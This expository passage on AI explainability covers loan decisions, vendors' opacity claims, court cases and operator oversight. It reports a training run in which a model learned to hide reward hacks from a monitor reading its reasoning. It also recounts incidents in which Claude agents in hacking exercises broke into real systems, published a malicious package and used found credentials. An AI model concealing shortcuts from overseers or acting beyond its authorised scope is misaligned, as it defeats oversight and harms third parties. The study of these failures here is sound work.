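A developer might try to solve this by training models to write better reasoning, but training can only reward reasoning that looks better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its safety work on that model, describes a training run in which this happened by accident. Google wanted to discourage reward hacks, which are shortcuts for scoring well on a task without properly doing it, but it mistakenly applied a penalty for them to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

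The training run was small and was not part of any released model, including Gemini 4 Argon. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

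If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. A developer who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem had more than halved.

A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and only giving up the shortcut reduces its reward. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

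OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that light pressure of this kind, applied by training against a monitor that reads the reasoning, can make a model both more capable and better behaved. But the Google run is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on people's preferences made justifications for wrong answers more convincing. Training a model to give explanations that look good can make them less informative, and readers can't tell from the explanations themselves that this has happened.

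### Who needs a faithful account

As Fok and Weld argued, people who can check an answer directly often don't need the model's explanation to be faithful to how it reached that answer. A valid proof or a reliable source is just as good if the model found it after reaching the answer.

Someone who wants to assign blame needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one could send the complaint to the wrong person. If the manager's note led to our applicant's refusal, the manager bears some of the blame. If the cause was someone else's missed payment, whoever keeps the bank's records is at fault.

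The same is true when AI systems act on their own. Davies and Bearman describe an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without authorisation. Anyone investigating such a case has to find out whether the agents were following badly written instructions or acting against clear ones. If the agents' reasoning merely made their actions look sensible, it could hide which of these happened.

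The explanation can also mislead an engineer. If it cites the missed payment, the engineer might change how the model treats missed payments and leave it just as sensitive to managers' notes. But the engineer can check the explanation by deleting the note and running the model again, which the applicant usually can't do.

### Predicting the next answer

People who use a model regularly need to know how it will treat the next case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict this. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. The study found that explanations from language models of the time were often a poor guide to their other answers, and that more plausible explanations were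 no more accurate.

In the later experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. *From Plausible to Actionable* describes real introspection as unlikely. Both views could be partly right, because a model might write explanations that suit its own habits without examining how it reached a particular answer.

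The observers in those experiments were language models, and people seem to gain less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw only its answer to a related question, and then saw its explanation as well. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By Mayne and colleagues' measure, that is about 5% of the possible improvement, compared with at least 11% in their experiments.

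The participants' notes show why the explanations helped in some cases and not in others. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, which helped a participant work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed school lunches. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. Such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

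The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, so explanations from newer models may help people more. But when Hong and Roth gave the same task to a language model, its predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing yes or no at random. Experiments with language models as observers are therefore a weak guide to what people will learn from an explanation.

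Whether explanations help also depends on the kind of case. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions listed a few facts about a patient, an employee or a customer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended requests, which are closer to what people ask of a chatbot. Two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, gave explanations that did not help observers predict the models' behaviour. After further training, the models gave confident and specific accounts of what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong. The accounts helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, who predicted better without them.

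### Why imperfect reasoning is still useful evidence

A developer looking for misbehaviour doesn't need every piece of reasoning to be complete. Suppose a model has a fault that its reasoning discloses only 25% of the time, the rate Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use of hints. If the fault affects ten cases, and disclosure in one case doesn't depend on disclosure in another, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

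1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The developer will probably find the fault, but an applicant who was refused once has only a 25% chance of learning why. The calculation fails if the model's explanations never include a particular kind of influence, however many cases the developer reads.

Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal more than watching what it does. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, a weaker model, could detect shortcuts in programming tasks by reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, and that this could be far more effective than looking only at o3-mini's actions and outputs. OpenAI has also said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

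There is most reason to rely on a model's written reasoning when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, as most people do when multiplying two large numbers. A model can follow a hint to answer C without writing any steps down, so it can easily leave the hint out of its reasoning. Hint tests may therefore make written reasoning look less trustworthy than it is on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues, whose work Davies and Bearman cite, found that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the chain of thought to do the task.

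However, newer models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. OpenAI reports that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without it "is greatly expanded", and that the model can control what its reasoning contains much better than earlier models. A model would probably need this control to mislead anyone deliberately, but that doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra uses it that way.

Google found that Gemini 4 Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. This is only limited reassurance because, according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet.

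Developers can test whether a model still needs written reasoning for a task by having it attempt the task without any. If the model does just as well, the reasoning it normally writes may have little to do with how it gets the answer.

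## Vendors' claims that a system cannot be explained

An engineer can check a model's explanation of its output by rerunning the model. But a bank that bought the model may have to ask the vendor what happened, and the vendor may answer that nobody can explain the system.

Burrell's three sources of opacity help readers work out what a vendor means by saying that a system cannot be explained. If the source is secrecy, the vendor understands the system but won't say how it works, perhaps to protect its profits or to stop people from gaming the system. If the source is lack of expertise, the information is available, but only to people who can read code or statistics. If the source is scale, even the engineers who built the system can't follow how it combines its inputs.

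A points table can be opaque in the first two ways. Applicants can't see it if the bank keeps it secret, and most can't read it if the bank publishes it only as program code. The bank could fix either problem quickly. A large neural network would remain opaque even if the vendor published every weight.

### "Nobody can explain it"

The claim that a system cannot be explained is mostly true of the inner workings of large language models, and the companies that build them admit it. Amodei's call for more interpretability research starts from that admission. When OpenAI published a method for finding concepts inside GPT-4 in 2024, it wrote that it did not yet know how to make sense of the activity inside language models.

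A refused applicant is asking about something else. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at when US law requires people to explain their decisions. They found that the law usually wants an answer to at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

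A tester can answer these questions about an AI system by changing the inputs and recording the output. For instance, to find out whether race affected a loan decision, the tester submits the same application with only the race changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that AI systems can usually give the explanations that the law already requires of people, though sometimes at considerable cost.

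Much of the effort of making an AI system explainable goes into planning ahead. A doctor can often explain a diagnosis months later from memory and notes, but an AI system keeps only the records its designers set it up to keep. Someone has to store the inputs to each decision and the version of the model that produced it, and the designers have to anticipate which factors people will ask about. If nobody recorded applicants' ages, a tester can't find out whether the system inferred age from shopping habits and used it in its decisions. Leaving sensitive data out of a system can therefore make discrimination harder to find.

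Some inputs are also hard to change one at a time. To test whether a security camera treats men and women differently, the tester needs two faces that are alike in everything except gender. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so the bank would have to run our applicant's file several times with the manager's note and several times without it. If the model recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 4 of 20 without, the note clearly affected its recommendation.

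To test a vendor's claim that a system cannot be explained, one can ask the vendor which question nobody can answer, then have it rerun a few refused applications with one fact changed. If the vendor can do that, the claim is false for the applicant's purposes, though it may still be true for an engineer's. Changing an input can show that a model rates asthma patients as low-risk, but only if someone thinks to try asthma, and it won't show why the model learned the pattern.

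Doshi-Velez and colleagues think an AI system should be able to give an explanation wherever the law would require one from a person, since otherwise decision-makers could use software to avoid accountability. They accept that other evidence is sometimes better. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved some of its properties, and group statistics can reveal a bias that no single refusal shows, though they can't show who was to blame for a particular decision.

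### Complexity as a legal excuse

US credit law requires every lender to give reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that using a complex model does not exempt a lender from this duty. A lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is not a defence, and a lender may not use a complex model if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

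A lender must give the reasons that actually counted, even if they look strange to the applicant. The official commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender that uses a sample form can't just tick the listed reason that comes closest. The circular also warns that lenders who use software such as LIME and SHAP must be able to validate the software's approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

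The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed it as withdrawn when last updated in April 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's notice did not question the conclusions of any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

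America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* points out that guidance of this kind never had the force of law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. Applicants can still sue under the Act, though lenders probably face less risk of enforcement by the CFPB itself, which Morgan Lewis says has dismissed most of its enforcement actions.

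The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the latest federal document on the subject, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the agency's term for AI in general, taken from a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The OCC's framework helps examiners decide what to look at and sets no enforceable standards.

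Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants applicants guaranteed an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Existing law already requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so the weakness is more in supervision than in the rule.

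Colorado has given banks duties they can meet however complex their models are. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Under this law, our applicant would see the false record of a missed payment, even if nobody could say how the network had weighed it.

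### "It is a trade secret"

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, a defendant could not learn how a company had calculated a score that a judge used in sentencing him, because the method was a trade secret. Loomis denied prosecutors' claim that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

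The developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how COMPAS weighed its inputs. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence because the judge had independent grounds for it and the score had not been decisive. The court also noted that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score.

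That check would catch a conviction belonging to someone else, but not a factor that was given the wrong weight. *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2017) describes how Loomis was also worried that COMPAS took account of his sex. Northpointe could have answered that by rerunning his assessment as if he were a woman and reporting how the score changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such tests show how a factor affected the result without revealing the inside of the system. Northpointe could also have named the comparison population in one sentence.

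The court did require that judges who receive a COMPAS score also receive warnings. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) lists two of them. Some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS rates minorities as high-risk disproportionately often, and nobody had yet tested it in Wisconsin. Warnings may not do much. The report on Loomis had already stated that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison, and the prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway.

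A group of teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, software from the SAS Institute that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and aimed to fire 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. Courthouse News reported that SAS refused to show its algorithms to the teachers or the district. The district was therefore making decisions with scores it couldn't check. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

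In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers claimed that the district denied them due process by using scores from a secret method owned by the vendor SAS to fire teachers. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the claim to proceed. He reasoned that if a secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of firing people with it, without requiring SAS to disclose it. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to use the scores to fire teachers for as long as nobody could verify them.

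The score mattered less in Loomis's case than in Houston. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas a Houston teacher could lose a job over an EVAAS rating. But both courts let the vendor keep its secret and put conditions on the operator. The EU's Court of Justice went further in CK's case by letting a regulator or judge see the secret and decide how much of it to disclose to CK.

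A trade secret doesn't stop an operator from testing whether a system works. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

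Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. If that is right, a hospital can't rely on the vendor's figure without testing the model on its own patients.

In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found a likely reason for the gap. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the patient's whole stay, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have drawn much of its signal from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis. The researchers could find this because they had the patients' records and the times of the predictions.

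The sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, so its opacity had little to do with its size. Epic could have told hospitals and outside researchers far more about what the model relied on.

### "Explaining it would cost accuracy"

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, attacked this claim in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that when data come in columns with clear meanings, such as age or income, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

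- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had reached a similar result in 2018, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They compared COMPAS with logistic regression, using records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about 45% of whom reoffended within two years.

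| Method | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Up to 137 | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 (age and number of previous convictions) | 66.8% |

Always predicting that a defendant would not reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, so all three methods did only moderately well. The vendor, by then called Equivant, replied that its risk score uses six inputs and that the remaining questions serve other purposes. It also took the result as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. Equivant did not explain in either reply why defendants should accept a secret formula when two facts from a court file predict equally well.

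Rudin generally expects such results because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which is called predictive multiplicity. If there are enough of these models, at least one is likely, though not certain, to be simple. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s did give up some accuracy for readability, but Caruana and colleagues later avoided that loss, so it may have come more from the simple models of the time than from readability itself.

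In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues compared models in two areas of public policy. They measured explainability by what people could do with a model, such as anticipate its output or name its most important input. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. People did not understand the supposedly interpretable models better than the opaque ones, and giving them more information about a model sometimes made them do worse. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that a readable model will be less accurate, but a bank that buys one should still check whether its loan officers understand it.

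A bank can easily test this claim for a lending system. It can train the best readable model it can on the same data, or hire someone to do so, and compare the two systems on the same past borrowers. Rudin suggests that organisations offering an opaque model should have to report this comparison. If the opaque system is right about 86% of 10,000 borrowers and the readable one about 85%, the readable one makes 100 more mistakes. The bank can then consider whether its officers would catch more than 100 mistakes by seeing what went into each score.

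This evidence comes from tables in which each column already means something, and none of it covers language models. A single pixel or fragment of a word means very little, so a network has to learn concepts from millions of them. No one has a points table that can summarise a contract or answer a medical question, and a developer is right to say that a readable substitute would be much worse at such tasks.

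A vendor may apply this point to tasks where it doesn't hold. Language models are good at reading the payslips and letters in a loan application, but the decision may depend on only a few facts. The bank could use a language model to extract the applicant's income and job tenure, and the points table to score them. An officer could check each figure against the payslip, and the applicant would get a full explanation of the score.

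### "Our product explains itself"

Many vendors promise the opposite and sell systems that give reasons with every output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest treating the part that explains as a separate product with its own test. An explanation implies a prediction about what the system would do if the facts were slightly different, and a tester can change the facts and see:

faithfulness = altered cases in which the explanation predicts the right output ÷ all altered cases tested

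In the version of the bank's system with the extra 10-point deduction, our applicant scores 45. If the vendor's software gives her the explanation that each year in the job is worth 5 points, it implies that staying one more year, the easiest change she could make, would raise her score only to 50 and she would be refused again. In fact, a third year would also remove the extra deduction, so she would score 60 and get the loan.

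A high overall rate can hide such failures. Suppose the vendor makes one small change to the files of 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom the bank had refused, and the explanations correctly predict the new decision in 950 cases. The vendor can advertise 95% faithfulness. But if all 50 failures are among the refused applicants, who most need an explanation, the rate for that group is 75%. Small changes also rarely alter a decision. If only 6% of them do, software that always predicts "no change" would score 94%. The bank should therefore ask for separate results for refusals and for changes that reversed the decision.

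Doshi-Velez and colleagues see an advantage in measuring faithfulness as a rate, because regulators could then require explanations most of the time and let a system use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. But those cases may be the ones involving applicants with unusual circumstances, who may also have the most reason to question the result.

Heat maps need a different test, since it is often unclear what they predict. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. With some popular methods, the heat maps hardly changed. Those maps had mostly traced edges in the picture, so a radiologist couldn't have learned much from them about what the network relied on. A hospital could ask a vendor to repeat this test on its product.

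A vendor who also claims that explanations make a product safer needs evidence from tests with users, because even faithful explanations may not help users catch errors.

### Reasoning that vendors withhold

Chatbot vendors often say that the model's written reasoning shows how it works, while showing customers only part of it. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, it hid the full chain of thought and displayed a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies, or to show users reasoning that might break them.

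Anthropic at first showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning, and in its documentation it gave preventing misuse as a reason. Google also replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries that spring. People who run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read all the text it generates.

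The argument about monitoring has some merit. In Google's accidental experiment, a penalty on what the model wrote taught it to take shortcuts without mentioning them, and a company that publishes all of its models' reasoning will feel pressure to tidy it up. That is a reason not to train the reasoning, but a vendor can leave it untrained and still show it to a customer who is investigating a harmful decision. Competitive advantage is an ordinary commercial motive, and publishing the reasoning does hurt the vendor because rivals can train their own models on it. But withholding it for that reason is secrecy in Burrell's sense and is unrelated to the limits of anyone's understanding.

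A summary also gives the customer a second account to doubt. If a model's reasoning discloses a planted hint in 70% of cases, and the summaries keep 80% of those disclosures, the customer will see it in

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

of cases. A bank can measure this final figure by planting hints in test files and reading the summaries. It can't tell whether a missing hint was absent from the reasoning or lost in the summary, which matters if it wants the vendor to fix the problem.

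The vendor has the full reasoning and could give it to investigators. If the vendor fears copying, it could instead give the reasoning to an auditor bound by confidentiality. However, even the full reasoning may be incomplete.

A bank's demands of a vendor should depend on whether the vendor is withholding an answer or doesn't have one. A vendor that knows the answer, as Northpointe knew its comparison population and Epic knew its model's weights, should disclose it, at least to the operator and to whoever reviews disputed decisions. If nobody knows, the bank needs independent tests on its own applicants, and it should not use the system for any decision where it must give reasons that it can't obtain. If the vendor refuses both disclosure and testing, the bank has no good grounds for rejecting anyone based on the system's score.

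## What operators need in order to oversee a system

Once a bank has tested a vendor's system and decided to use it, the staff who run it every day mostly need to know where it tends to fail, how uncertain a given output is, and when to stop using it. They rarely need an explanation of how the system reached each output.

### Weaknesses, confidence and a stopping rule

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing where a system fails helps people. In two experiments, participants controlled a process that kept changing. Two groups had support from an AI system, and the researchers told only one of them about a specific weakness that could lead the system into error. The second experiment, which was more demanding, added a third group that worked without the system.

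People who knew about the weakness did better than those who didn't, especially when the system made a mistake. Once they had worked with the system, knowing about the weakness made no difference to how much they trusted it. In the second experiment, people with the system's support also did better than those working alone. Unlike a reason attached to every output, such a warning takes no time to read while the process is running. But the researchers already knew the weakness and could describe it, which may not be true of an operator.

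Knowing where errors cluster helps operators because they don't have time to check every output. Suppose a bank's system scores 1,000 loan applications a week and gets 50 wrong. Of those 50 errors, 40 involve the 100 applicants who are self-employed. The loan officers have time to examine 100 files closely. If they choose the self-employed applicants' files, they will come across 40 of the errors, compared with about 5 if they choose files at random.

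A system's confidence can also direct their attention, provided that it is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence are right. The bank can then work out when a check is worth making:

check if (1 − confidence) × share of errors a check catches × cost of an error > cost of a check

If an error costs the bank €1,000 and a €20 check always catches it, officers should check any output with less than 98% confidence. If checks catch only half the errors, the threshold falls to 96%. The bank first has to test on its own cases whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy, since a system can be confidently wrong, as the AI often was on Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions.

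The bank should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. Suppose it uses a language model to read incomes from payslips, and the model misread 2% of them in tests. Each week, an officer compares 200 randomly chosen readings with the payslips and expects to find about 4 errors. If the error rate were still 2%, the chance of finding 12 or more errors would be less than one in a thousand, so an officer who finds that many should suspend the system, even if nobody knows the cause yet.

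### What EU law will require vendors to tell operators

The EU's AI Act makes much of this information compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Under Article 13, the vendor ("provider" in the Act) must give the operator instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could do harm. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) lists these instructions as one of three layers of explanation, along with the vendor's technical documentation and the explanation that affected people can get under Article 86.

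Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. Article 26 requires the operator to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

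Little of this involves explaining a single output. Article 13 mentions information that helps to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", and the Act doesn't say which method to use. The choice matters because an unstable method can give different reasons for two nearly identical applicants, which an overseer could mistake for a fault in the system. Sovrano and colleagues rated common methods from 1 to 5, with LIME getting 1 for stability and SHAP 4. The scores are their own judgement, based on published research and revised from a first draft by ChatGPT.

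Operators can't rely on these articles yet. After a postponement in 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

### When a doctor or pilot has no time to check

In the US, whether a medical program counts as a regulated device depends partly on whether a health professional can check its advice. In 2016, Congress exempted programs that meet four conditions. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

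*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how a vendor can meet the last condition. The vendor should describe in plain language what the program is for, what data it needs, how its developers built it, which patients' data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA recommends this for all such programs, including complex or proprietary ones. It adds that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the program applied its logic to the patient.

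Programs for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also says that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they have to act urgently. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against this program, but it would regulate a version that predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras's presentation of the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), also gives a sepsis alarm program as an example of a regulated device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said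 when a decision counts as time-critical.

A program regulated as a device can still be used, but the FDA oversees its safety and effectiveness. When doctors have no time to check a recommendation, the regulator's scrutiny can partly replace theirs. This is a sensible division of labour, but the exemption depends on what a program is intended to let doctors do, and doctors with enough time and information may still miss an error, as some readers in the Seoul study did. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

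Pilots have even less time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists flight crews or works alongside them. The guidance separates the explanations that pilots and other users need during operations from those that engineers and accident investigators need. For pilots, EASA wants designers to decide which outputs need an explanation, how detailed each explanation should be and when it should appear, given how urgent the situation is. Pilots should also get an indication of how reliable the output is, and be able to ask for more detail.

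Suppose a system advises a crew to divert to another airport. The pilots may need to know only that the runway at their destination is too short for the current wind and weight, which they can check against their own figures. If the advice turns out to be wrong, investigators need to know the sensor readings, which version of the model was running and what the crew saw. EASA therefore also wants the system to record the data needed after the flight to explain its behaviour.

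### When the vendor has the records

An operator may have a duty to explain a decision without having the evidence to do so. Suppose the applicant scores 55 in February and our bank refuses her, the vendor updates the model in March, and she complains in May. The bank runs her file again and gets 62, which is enough for a loan. If the bank kept only the original score, it can't tell whether the difference comes from the update, a change in her data or a mistake in February.

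Article 26 of the AI Act will require operators to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. An applicant may complain after that period, and a log may record a score without the data behind it. Instructions and test results don't fill these gaps, because they describe the system in general rather than the applicant's case.

The bank has to deal with this before it buys the system. The contract could require the vendor to supply the inputs, output and model version for every decision, to announce updates, and to keep old versions so that the bank can rerun disputed cases.

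### Before an agent acts

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending emails or buying things. Its operator may have to approve an action before anyone can see the result. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that show what the operator would need to know.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. In each case, a Claude model was attacking a fictional target in a hacking exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it broke into real organisations' systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen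 outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

If an operator had been asked to approve that upload, Mythos 5's own account would have been reassuring, because its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. The operator would have needed facts from other sources, such as who owned the address, whether it was within the scope of the exercise and whether anyone could undo the upload.

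The wording of a question also affects the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed the records and asked the model whether it had permission to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that the permission did not cover it. An approval form that asks for the name of the person who gave permission should therefore be more useful than one with a box marked "authorised".

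Approving every action an agent takes is impractical, so it makes more sense for operators to require approval for actions that reach outside the agreed systems, spend money, publish something, delete data or use login details the agent has found. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and an operator who spent a minute on each would have needed about 31 hours.

The operator also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. In replays, a reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

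Agents also need a way to abandon a task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times and went on to attack someone else's system. In the remaining incident, an internal research model lost access to its target and then broke into neighbouring systems. When Anthropic replayed that incident with an option to end the task without penalty, the model took that option every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

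### Finding out afterwards why it acted

In July, Anthropic reported, based on the models' written reasoning, that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

By then its researchers had also interrupted the records at various points to question the models, examined the models' internal activity, and edited the records to see whether the models would act differently. The last method is like rerunning a loan application with one fact changed. The researchers studied three of the incidents in depth.

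| Model | How its reasoning described the real systems | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | As simulated | Signs that the internet was real barely changed its actions, but a flat statement that the host was real stopped the original upload plan |
| Internal research model | As part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point, and never when the company's name was fictitious |
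| Claude Opus 4.7 | As real, but part of the exercise | It engaged with the real site in 69% of replays, 67% with added proof that the company was real, and 23% with a notice forbidding access |

The replays support a fairly clear explanation of what Opus 4.7 did. The model had correctly concluded that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but it had assumed that it had permission. An engineer who tried to prevent a repeat by making real systems easier to recognise would not have addressed that assumption.

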